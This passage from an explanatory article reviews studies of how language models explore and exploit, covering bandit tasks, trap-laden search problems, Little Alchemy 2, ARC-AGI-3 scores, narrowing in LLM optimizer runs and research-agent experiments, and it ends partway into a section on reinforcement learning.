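A player might have tried one slot machine ten times, for an average of 60 points, and another only once, for 55. The player could then choose the second machine because one trial gives so little information about it, which is *directed exploration*, or because of noise in the decision, which is *random exploration*. Random exploration would happen just as often if the player had tried both machines ten times. UCB1's bonus for little-tried arms is purely directed exploration.

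The Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, separates directed exploration from random exploration. The experimenter dictates the first four plays on two machines, either two on each or three on one and one on the other. The participant then has either one free choice or six. New information is no use when only one choice is left, so if participants with six choices pick the less-played machine more often on the first of them, the increase is directed exploration. If both machines have been played twice and participants with six choices pick the one with the lower average more often, that increase is random exploration. People do more of both when they have six choices.

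In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave a version of this task to GPT-3, which showed little directed exploration, according to *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But a model can earn well on two machines without directed exploration, so Zhang and colleagues compared models and people on two tasks, one of them much harder. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

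The easier task, which 45 people had already done, had two machines with fixed average payoffs and ten plays per game. The harder one, which 31 people had done, had four machines whose average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and drifted over 300 plays. Each average tended to move towards 50, halving its distance in about 42 plays, but it also changed randomly. A machine that was poor at play 50 could easily be the best at play 200, so a good player has to keep checking machines that looked bad earlier.

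For each player, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates directed from random exploration. Reasoning before the choice made the models explore in a more directed way on both tasks. On two machines, it raised both kinds of exploration to the human level. On the drifting machines, the models still did not direct their exploration effectively, and people had lower regret than the models and the standard algorithms. Some reasoning models came close to human regret in certain conditions.

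For some models, the prompt stayed the same and only the reasoning was switched on or off, so the reasoning probably caused the change. The algorithms' weaker performance is less surprising, since methods such as UCB1 assume that payoffs stay fixed.

### Labels that replace exploration

Unlike a bandit algorithm, which uses only numbers, a language model also reads the names of the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points respectively, so trying each once was enough to learn all the payoffs. The researchers varied only the names, which were random strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swapped names.

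The table gives the results for ranked names when the model's task was to recommend clothes. A regret of 0 means choosing the best arm every time, and 1 means choosing the worst every time.

| Player | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

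OLMo chose the arm named "Highest" in nearly every round of every run and never found that it paid the least. Names that gave a rank mostly didn't affect Gemini, but when the names called for knowledge of clothing and climate, its regret rose from 0.07 with helpful names to 0.56 with misleading ones.

Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from rational choice. That seems too strict, since in ordinary life a field called "Arid Desert" probably grows less grain, and the helpful names did save trials. The mistake was not checking the label when a check took two trials and could benefit the rest of the run. In evaluations, a model that scores well on a task with sensible names may have explored very little.

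Qwen and OLMo were also much more likely to try another arm after a negative first result than after a positive one, even though adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the problem unchanged. A greedy player who assumed that every untried arm was worth zero would do the same, staying with an arm that paid 25 and leaving one that paid −25. The models tried more arms when told to explore and warned that the names might mislead. The effect on regret varied a great deal between models and settings, and the smaller differences are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

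### Three searches with traps

A bandit problem has few arms. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested models on three larger search tasks, each with a trap that gives good results early. A model has a fixed number of queries, usually 36 or 48, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible value.

In *HillSearch*, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The main curve has seven broad hills up to 5 high and one narrow spike 20 high. The spike stands above all the hills over a stretch only about a quarter of a unit wide, but 48 evenly spaced queries are about 0.21 apart, so at least one must land in that stretch.

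In *TreeSearch*, the model explores a network of 772 points, starting from a root with six gateways that each lead to five chains. Three of the gateways are traps, where values start at 2, climb by 1 a step to 8, and then gain 1 every four steps, reaching about 16 after some 40 steps. Behind the other three, values start at 1 and climb by 4 a step, reaching 45 at the twelfth point. The trap chains look better only at their first point, and the prompt says that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so no chain can climb faster than a good one. A careful player could use 12 queries to check the first two points of one chain behind each gateway, and then follow a good chain to its end with 10 more.

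In *MaxSatSearch*, the model sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has satisfied. Eighty of them are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be in the right positions. The other 40 do not involve those switches and are much easier to satisfy a few at a time. A player who changes one switch at a time can gradually satisfy more of the 40, but the score cannot exceed 0.33 without the 80 copies. On average, 11 in 16 random starting positions have at least two of the four switches wrong, so changing any single switch gives no information about the 80 copies. A new random setting of all the switches satisfies them one time in 16.

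The comparison players were short programs. The HillSearch program spread 80% of its queries over the whole interval and used the rest near the best point. The TreeSearch program chose at random among the available points but favoured those that followed a high value. The MaxSatSearch program tried random settings for half the budget and then changed one switch at a time. With 48 queries, the programs scored 0.97, 0.96 and 0.84 respectively.

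No model beat the program on any task in the main results. The table shows scores for a single run of 48 queries, then for the best of four separate runs of 12 queries each.

| Model | HillSearch, one run | HillSearch, four runs | TreeSearch, one run | TreeSearch, four runs | MaxSatSearch, one run | MaxSatSearch, four runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
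| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The comparison may be a little unfair, because the same people wrote the programs and designed the traps. Spending 80% of the budget on broad sampling works well for finding a narrow spike but poorly for climbing a single smooth hill. However, the programs did not depend on careful tuning, since in HillSearch spending anywhere from 50% to 100% of the budget on broad sampling still beat every model. The prompt also told the models that the curve might have many local peaks.

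Qwen2.5-7B's query records show what went wrong. In HillSearch, it spread out its first few queries and made nearly all the others close to peaks it had already found. In MaxSatSearch, it changed very few switches at a time, and in some runs it repeated the same setting once it had found a high score. In TreeSearch, it went straight down whichever chain it had entered.

A player who enters a random gateway in TreeSearch and always goes straight down scores 45 half the time and about 16 otherwise, which averages about 0.68 of the maximum. Extra queries barely help if the player responds to a long trap by trying another chain behind the same gateway. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 with 36 or 48 queries and 0.72 with 60. Four fresh starts of 12 queries each would find at least one good gateway about 94% of the time, and 12 queries are just enough to finish a good chain. That predicts a score of about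 0.95, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 0.96. Independent choices of gateway therefore seem sufficient to explain the gain from splitting the budget, without any improvement in the individual runs.

The format of the task may partly explain this habit. After each query, the program listed the points that had just become available. In the middle of a chain, that was only the next point down. A model that picked from the latest list would go straight down without considering the alternatives.

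Extra queries also did little to improve results on HillSearch. When the number of queries increased from 36 to 48, Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.30 to 0.33 and GPT-5 fell from 0.85 to 0.72, though with standard errors of about 5 points the fall may be partly chance. GPT-5 improved on TreeSearch, from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60. The programs were already close to the maximum on TreeSearch, so comparing growth rates is not very informative.

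Splitting the budget usually helped, but GPT-5 showed no consistent gain on MaxSatSearch, scoring 0.78 with one run and 0.82, 0.74 and 0.76 with two, three and four. On another version of the task with 36 queries, its score fell from 0.74 with one run to 0.51 with four. This agrees with the earlier result that restarts help least when a long run already does well. Very short runs can also lower the maximum possible score. Splitting 36 queries four ways in TreeSearch gives each run nine, which can reach at most 33 of the 45 points, or 0.73. No model scored above 0.71 with that split, and Qwen3-4B fell to 0.67 from 0.75 with one run.

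JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried replacing the model's record of the run with a summary at regular intervals, but only on Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries, the best number of summaries raised the model's scores from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. On 50 new random versions of each task, summaries also raised its scores, but it remained far behind the program. On HillSearch, for example, four summaries raised its score from 0.23 to 0.36, while the program scored 0.75.

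The summaries contained only facts the model had already seen, but they also included advice. They presented the work as an earlier agent's, included a question about whether that agent had got stuck near a local peak, and listed the largest gaps in the interval. In TreeSearch, they also included a warning against blindly continuing down the last path. So this experiment cannot show whether the model had lost track of its record or needed a reminder to explore.

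The study's strongest model, GPT-5, ran at the "minimal" setting, which largely turns off its private reasoning, though every answer had a field for a short explanation. The scores therefore underestimate what GPT-5 could do with more reasoning, by an unknown amount. More reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. On HillSearch, the medium setting raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.77 to 0.58. Both still gained from splitting the budget.

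### Little Alchemy 2

In these three tasks, the model can see where it could look next, but in the game *Little Alchemy 2* it has to think of combinations worth trying. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs among the game's 720 elements produce anything (about 1 in 75), so a player who picks pairs at random wastes most turns once the collection is large.

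*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with records from 29,493 human players. In 500 turns, Llama-3.1-8B found 9 elements on average, Llama-3.1-70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35. People found 42 in their first 500 turns. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, found 177.

Ninety per cent of the people stopped before 500 turns, while every model played all 500. This makes o1's lead over people look larger, and the other three models' shortfall look smaller, than if the people had kept playing. The game's recipes may also have been in the models' training data, and the experiment cannot separate recalling them from reasoning.

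Pan and colleagues then estimated how much uncertainty and empowerment influenced each player's choices. *Uncertainty*, calculated much like the UCB1 bonus, was higher for elements the player had rarely used. *Empowerment* was higher for elements likely to allow many more combinations. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People used both, while GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight. o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did.

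Raising the temperature made the three weaker models repeat old combinations less and try new ones more, but most of the new ones produced nothing. It increased their reliance on uncertainty but had no detectable effect on empowerment. The models tried plenty of unfamiliar pairs but lacked a good idea of which ones were promising. In the terms used earlier, this is a problem of proposal more than of allocation, so giving them a larger share of turns to explore would probably not have closed the gap with o1.

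The study's title comes from an analysis of Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity. Using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, Pan and colleagues found features that tracked uncertainty and the eventual choice in the first two layers, and one that tracked empowerment only at layer 72. They infer that the model makes its choice before it has worked out which elements would be most useful. But when they switched off the empowerment feature, the model relied on empowerment even less, which could not have happened if the choice were already final in the first layers. The information about empowerment therefore appears late, but still early enough to affect the choice.

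In the conference version, Pan and colleagues add that GPT-4o wrote short, sketchy reasoning, while DeepSeek's reasoning model repeatedly went over past attempts and possible combinations. That fits o1's success, but comparing different models cannot show that longer reasoning caused it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence that newer models explore better comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. The scores below come from the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

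| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | under 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The score for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September score is from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores, with 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its ARC-AGI-3 column includes runs in which the software preserves a model's reasoning between moves, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

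That difference in software has a large effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up threw away GPT-5.6's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and condensing old context instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. With the same kind of memory, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. A low score on the standard set-up may therefore mean that a model forgot what it learned by exploring, not that it explored too little.

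ARC Prize counts exploration as one of four abilities that the games require, along with working out the rules, identifying the goal, and planning. The overall score doesn't separate these abilities, but the number of actions gives more information about exploration. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even when the models succeeded. A model that wins in fewer moves than most people has learned enough to win without wasting many moves on exploring.

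The gain may not extend to every kind of unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. If so, it would need to explore less because it would already know what to expect. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

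Small or cheaper models can still score far below the leaders. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October 2026 and Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September.

ARC-AGI-3 also differs from the searches with traps in how clearly it shows players that they have gone wrong. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a player who misunderstands a level fails to finish it. In TreeSearch, a player at the end of a trap has 16 points and no sign that 45 were available, much like the water-jar students whose long method kept working. A model could be very good at exploring until it finds a solution and still stop too early when that solution is only adequate.

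## Narrowing in long optimization and research runs

Engineering tasks often have a score but no known best score. A program can nearly always be made faster, and its current speed doesn't show how fast a different version could be. Researchers increasingly give such tasks to an *LLM optimizer*, software that prompts a language model for candidates, scores them automatically, puts the best ones and their scores into the next prompt, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

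### How selection removes approaches

Ran and colleagues describe each round of this loop as a draw from a mixture of approaches:

q(x | H) = Σ_p P(p | H) × q(x | p, H)

Here H is the record so far, P(p | H) is the probability that the next candidate uses approach p, and q(x | p, H) is the probability of candidate x within that approach. If P is concentrated on one approach, the search has narrowed, even if every new candidate is different.

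Selection can narrow a search without anyone intending it. Suppose the software keeps the ten fastest programs. Versions of approach A take 10 to 14 milliseconds. Approach B could reach 5 milliseconds after twenty revisions, but its first version takes 20. Once ten versions of A exist, the software compares B's first draft with polished versions of A and leaves it out of the next prompt, so the model goes on revising A.

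Ran and colleagues looked for this pattern in 80 runs in which models wrote *kernels*, programs that run on graphics processors. Each run had 200 attempts at one of four operations that language models use. Across all the runs, the models introduced a new approach 186 times, not counting the first approach in each run.

| First version of the new approach | Cases | Never tried again | Median number of later versions |
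| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster than the run's best so far | 73 | 3% | 59 |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 23% | 5 |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 36% | 1 |

The order is the same among approaches that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so lack of time does not explain it. But a slow first version is some evidence that an approach is bad, so dropping it may be sensible.

The approach used in the expert's program is a better test because it was known to be good. Models switched to it in 18 runs after starting with a different approach, and in 16 of those runs its first version was slower than the best program so far. In 11 of the 18, it later produced the run's fastest program. In one run, its first version took almost four times as long as the best program so far, but after 63 more versions it ended a third faster than the expert's own program. In another, its first version took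 2.3 times as long, and the model never returned to it despite having 73 attempts left. Claude Sonnet 5 made 16 of the 18 switches and DeepSeek V4 Flash made the other two. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B never switched to the expert's approach, so their problem came earlier, in proposing it.

Notes can narrow a search as well. The optimizer ExLLM keeps a written summary of what has worked. On a task that required choosing 5 of the 217 members of a residence-hall network, DeepSeek's summary limited all candidates to eight named members, leaving 56 possible choices out of 3.8 billion.

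### The effective count

To measure narrowing, Ran and colleagues label a run's best candidates by approach and calculate the *effective count*, the exponential of the entropy:

N_eff = exp(−Σ π_p ln π_p)

where π_p is the share of candidates that use approach p. If 50 candidates divide evenly between two approaches, the effective count is 2. If 49 use one approach and a single candidate uses the other, it is only 1.10, although a simple count would still give 2. Among the ten fastest kernels, a split of 8, 1 and 1 between three approaches gives 1.89, and a split of 7, 2 and 1 gives 2.23.

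In one set of runs, the models designed drug-like molecules, and each molecule was labeled by its *scaffold*, its core of rings and the links between them. With four language models from 2026, the average effective count of scaffolds among the 50 best molecules fell from about 40 near the start to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end. In the kernel runs, the ten fastest programs ended with 1.03 to 1.14 effective approaches on average, though for three of the four models the text of those programs still differed considerably.

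The effective count is a reliable measure of diversity only if its labels distinguish different ideas. PiEvo, an optimizer that keeps an explicit list of approaches, ended its molecular runs with a seemingly healthy count of about 31 effective scaffolds, but in one of those runs, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy of building molecules around large rings. The best score in that run had barely moved since attempt 1,295 of 5,000. Counting scaffolds can overstate diversity when many share one idea, and understate it when two good ideas use the same scaffold.

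### Diagnosing a collapse

A narrow search may have found the right approach. Ran and colleagues therefore call the evidence for a harmful collapse strong only if the run ends with a large reference gap, its best candidates are narrow, and it plateaued with at least 30% of its budget left.

| | Molecules | Residence-hall network | Kernels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | 5,000 candidates | 10,850 | 200 |
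| Large gap | Score below 4.3 (best known: 4.699) | At least twice the error of the best published choice | At least twice as slow as the expert's program |
| Narrowing | At most 3 effective scaffolds in the best 50 | At most about 32 effective members in the best 50 choices | At most 2 effective approaches in the fastest 10 |
| Plateau | Later gains of at most 0.01 | Error falls by at most 1% | Later gains close at most 10% of the gap to the expert |

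A run with a large gap that meets only one of the other two conditions usually counts as limited support. A run without a large gap always counts as not established. The totals cover 161 runs, with four kinds of optimizer and several language models.

| Task | Runs | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence-hall network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
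| Kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 161 | 89 (55.3%) | 37 | 35 |

Although 78.3% of the runs show some support for collapse, the 55.3% with strong support is more informative, because a run can count as limited support without any sign of narrowing. On the residence-hall network, for example, Qwen's runs kept about 99 effective members on average, but four of the five counted as limited support because they had stalled far from the reference.

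The results also depend heavily on the model. In the kernel runs with ExLLM, the evidence was strong in 17 of 20 runs for GPT-5.4, 15 for Qwen, 10 for DeepSeek and 6 for Sonnet 5. On one operation, Sonnet 5's search was as narrow as the others', with an effective count of 1.2, but it narrowed to good programs, which beat the expert's by about a quarter on average.

Results from two control tasks support the same conclusion. On the dolphin network, where the true optimum is known, each model's average error was within 5% of the optimum, and none of the 25 runs counted as a collapse. On a simple kernel, all 25 runs with ExLLM finished in less than half the expert's time, and 24 of them ended with at most two effective approaches.

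### Questions about the thresholds and references

The cut-offs are provisional. One molecular run missed strong support because its effective count of approaches was 3.01 against a limit of 3, and another because only 29.5% of its budget remained when it plateaued. Ran and colleagues varied the kernel thresholds, this time including the older GPT-4o. At the standard settings, 49 of 82 runs met all three conditions. Requiring only 20% of the budget to remain raised this to 55 runs, and requiring 50% lowered it to 36. Changing the limit on effective approaches to 1.5 or 3 made little difference, giving 47 and 50 runs. The exact percentage therefore depends on the thresholds, but the pattern holds at any reasonable setting.

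The measure looks only at the best candidates, and the ten fastest programs will tend to share an approach whenever one is better than the rest, even if the model keeps trying others. For kernels, Ran and colleagues also measured the 20 most recent working programs and found 46 collapses, compared with 49 among the ten fastest, so the models had mostly stopped proposing alternatives.

A large gap between a model's result and the reference does not by itself establish over-exploitation. The best known molecule is the best result from 100 earlier runs, so a better answer exists and a language model can find it, but a typical run might not find it with the same budget. The kernel reference comes from human experts, and GPT-5.4's and Qwen's programs took on average 22 to 74 times as long to run. A model that far behind may be unable to write a good program with any approach.

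### Adding variety and giving hints

If narrowing were the whole problem, adding variety should help. Ran and colleagues tried several ways to add it on the molecular task, where the highest possible score is 5.

| Change | Average best score |
| --- | --- |
| None (four models) | 4.03 |
| More proposals that ignore earlier candidates | 4.05 |
| Higher temperature (three models, 4.05 without the change) | 4.09 |
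| Web search | 4.11 |
| Two models proposing together (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of which learns during the run (MCCE) | 4.29 |

Of these 65 runs with added variety, 35 still showed strong evidence of collapse and 13 showed limited evidence. Only four scored above 4.6, close to the best known molecule. The gain from combining two models is doubtful, because GPT-4o alone averaged 4.19. GPT-4o repeated itself much less than the newer models, but its 50 best molecules contained only 1.06 effective scaffolds.

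PiEvo revises its list of approaches when results differ from its predictions. If a poor approach keeps giving the poor results PiEvo predicts, nothing triggers a revision, so PiEvo can get stuck on that approach, like a greedy player who keeps choosing a decoy.

The researchers gave the models hints to test whether they could use a better approach if they had one. The hints described the kind of molecule behind the best known results, without naming any molecule, and came either at the start or after the models had used 40% of their budget.

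| Model | No hint | Hint after 40% | Hint from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

With the hint, all five DeepSeek runs reached the best known score, even when the hint came late. DeepSeek could therefore develop the approach, but had failed to come up with it or stay with it on its own. The hint didn't help Qwen at all on this task, but on the residence-hall network it reduced Qwen's average error by 53% and did nothing for Sonnet 5.

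For kernels, the researchers compared three hints given from the start. In the first, they warned the model that such searches tend to settle early on one design and asked for a fundamentally different one. Compared with runs without a hint, this made the final program faster in 28 of 48 runs and slower in 12, and 1.17 times as fast on average. Naming the expert's approach lowered the average speed to 0.83 times the no-hint speed, and adding an outline of the implementation brought it to 1.07 times. The models often adopted the expert's approach but wrote a slow version of it.

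Of these tests, the general warning comes closest to dividing the same budget differently, because the model still has to come up with the ideas. The gain from the warning suggests some over-exploitation, but it is small compared with the gap to the expert's program. Most of that gap probably comes from missing ideas and weak implementations.

### Guessing a paper's idea by asking questions

An optimizer's results depend on both the quality of its ideas and how well it carries them out. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to carry out ideas by turning research into a game like Twenty Questions. A model reads the problem that a published paper addresses and tries to work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. A second model, which has the full paper, answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". The player writes down its best guess every ten questions,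 and three other models later score each guess from 1 to 10 by how much of the solution it contains. When people compared pairs of guesses, their majority view matched the scores 91% of the time.

The game used 200 papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. All became public after the players' training data ended, a requirement that excluded the newest models. The six players were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

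Scores rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points over the first 10 questions and by 0.2 to 0.8 over the next 20. GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from the remaining 70 questions. Gemma and Sonnet improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

To find out how much the opening matters, Gao and colleagues took each of four models' best and worst games on a paper, cut both off after 10, 20 or 30 questions, and had the same model continue each one three times. When the games were cut off after 30 questions, the better openings led by 1.9 to 2.6 points at the cutoff, and their continuations finished 1.7 to 2.5 points ahead. The better opening finished ahead on 73% to 79% of the papers, compared with 63% to 68% when the games were cut off after 10 questions.

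This shows that 70 more questions rarely make up for a bad start. Committing too early is only one possible explanation, because a better opening also contains more useful answers, which remain useful to the end. The test did not include GPT-5.4, the only player that kept improving.

### Proposing questions and choosing among them

A lack of knowledge does not seem to fully explain the stall. Before the game, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS to list 30 possible solutions for each of 100 papers. On the 24 papers where both lists included the right idea, GPT-5.4 still outscored GPT-OSS by 2.28 points, compared with 2.54 points on all 100.

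Next, four models each proposed a question in every round, and one of them chose which to ask. The table gives the scores after 30 questions.

| Who proposed questions | Who chose | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS, one per round | No choice | 4.16 |
| GPT-OSS, four per round | GPT-OSS | 4.57 |
| All four models | Random choice | 4.43 |
| All four models | GPT-OSS | 5.20 |
| All four models | GPT-5.4 | 5.19 |
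| GPT-5.4, one per round | No choice | 5.78 |

As choosers, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 5.34 and 5.24, about a point more than each scored alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that weak models can recognize good questions but struggle to produce them.

The last two rows complicate this. GPT-5.4 could have scored about 5.78 by always choosing its own question, but it lost 0.59 points by sometimes choosing others. All four models were about equally good at choosing, but none identified one source as better than the rest. Better proposals probably helped the weak models more than better choices would have.

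In another experiment, the players received a survey of 20 to 42 possible techniques for the problem. One version included the paper's core idea without marking it as the answer. Another replaced only that phrase with a different real technique from the same family. Including the core idea raised the final score by 1.25 points for DeepSeek, 1.08 for GPT-OSS and 0.90 for Sonnet, but only 0.16 for GPT-5.4.

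The players chose selectively from the list, asking about the right idea in 67% to 89% of games, typically within the first three to six questions, and about the substitute in only 29% to 52%. So these models, like DeepSeek with the molecular hint, could use an idea they were unlikely to produce alone. Like the weaker models in Little Alchemy 2, they had more trouble proposing ideas than allocating effort among them.

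### Too few directions and too many

Gao and colleagues also turned 1,200 games into trees by having GPT-6 Astra decide whether each question followed up an earlier one or opened a new direction. Qwen and DeepSeek opened only 5.2 to 5.5 directions in 100 questions, and they usually stayed in the same direction after a "no". In one game, DeepSeek learned that a paper's method compressed a network using statistics of its weights, and then spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic.

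GPT-OSS had the opposite problem. It opened 13.7 directions per game, compared with 7.2 to 8.2 for the three stronger models, and was more likely to change direction after a "yes" than after a "no". GPT-5.4 followed up directly on a question 39% of the time after a "yes" and 24% after a "no".

Across all the games, the fitted curve of final score against number of directions is an inverted U that peaks at 8.3 directions. The fit allows for differences between models and between papers, so the pattern does not merely reflect strong models choosing moderate numbers. It is still a correlation, and telling GPT-OSS to open eight directions would not necessarily improve its guesses. A player who gets only "no" answers, for example, will open more directions because the game is going badly.

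GPT-OSS, which explored too widely, gained 1.04 points from the shared outside questions, while Qwen and DeepSeek, which explored too little, gained 1.09 and 1.07. These similar gains suggest that the number of directions explored is not the main problem.

### Early conclusions in research agents

A research agent that searches the web has to decide which claims to accept as it goes, and its later searches build on them. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, added software to such an agent that checks each conclusion before the agent accepts it. A language model estimates how far the conclusion would narrow the competing explanations (κ), how much conflicting information it would suppress (λ) and how much work undoing it would take (γ), each from 0 to 1. It also estimates TC, the chance that later research would expose a mistake. The agent may accept the conclusion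 if

(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC) < 0.35.

If the three estimates average 0.5, the conclusion passes when TC is 0.5 (the product is 0.25) and fails when TC is 0.2 (the product is 0.40). The idea is that an agent can be hasty when it is likely to discover its mistake. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the software withdraws it along with the plans and draft text that depended on it.

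With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, later evidence overturned 31.7% of the conclusions that the ordinary agent accepted and 13.1% of those accepted by the agent with the added checks. The ordinary agent's figure rose to 46.4% when the researchers made it start from the least plausible of five beliefs, and fell to 24.0% when it started from the most plausible.

This measure has a weakness, because an agent that never looks for contrary evidence would never have a conclusion overturned. Report quality is a safer guide. On two sets of 100 research tasks, the checks raised the share of expected findings that appeared in the reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models, and added 14% to the time taken. On one set, the share rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for GPT-4o and from 36.5% to 40.3% for GPT-5.4. The improvement is consistent, but most expected findings were still missing, so hasty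 conclusions probably explain only a small part of the shortfall.

### Comparison with human researchers

Unlike these experiments, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people doing the same work. It used eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. They only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code.

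The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

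The final score, regardless of how quickly a run reached it, has improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of recent acceleration. Models' speed at matching a good human result has improved much more than their ability to go far beyond it.

Newer models also narrowed less in these runs. Older ones such as o1 often spent the rest of their budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved in the last 10 of the 40 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Most runs with a multiplier below 0.5 only tuned a known recipe, while combinations of known methods were the most common above that level. Neither the experts' solutions nor any of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature.

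Models still had some weaknesses as experimenters. In the strongest human runs, researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to build on a lucky result. Every task had a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

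A multiplier of 2.3 does not rule out over-exploitation, because a model can beat the experts and still do worse than it would if it divided its 40 hours better. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test other ways of dividing the time. In ExLLM's loop, a fixed rule in the software determines which candidates the model sees next, while a researcher in TasteVal can return to an abandoned idea at any time. Some of the narrowing in the optimizers may therefore come from the selection rule, and the same model might search more broadly if it could choose what to pursue.

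## How reinforcement learning changes the range of approaches a model tries

Training can also narrow a model's search before it begins. Developers usually train reasoning models using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer of each attempt. RLVR changes π_i, the probability that the next attempt uses approach i, and may also change θ_i, the success rate of attempts that use it.

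### How rewards shift probability between approaches

Suppose a model has two approaches, A and B, and uses each half the time on every problem. Of 100 training problems, 80 can be solved only with A and 20 only with B, and an attempt with the right approach succeeds half the time.

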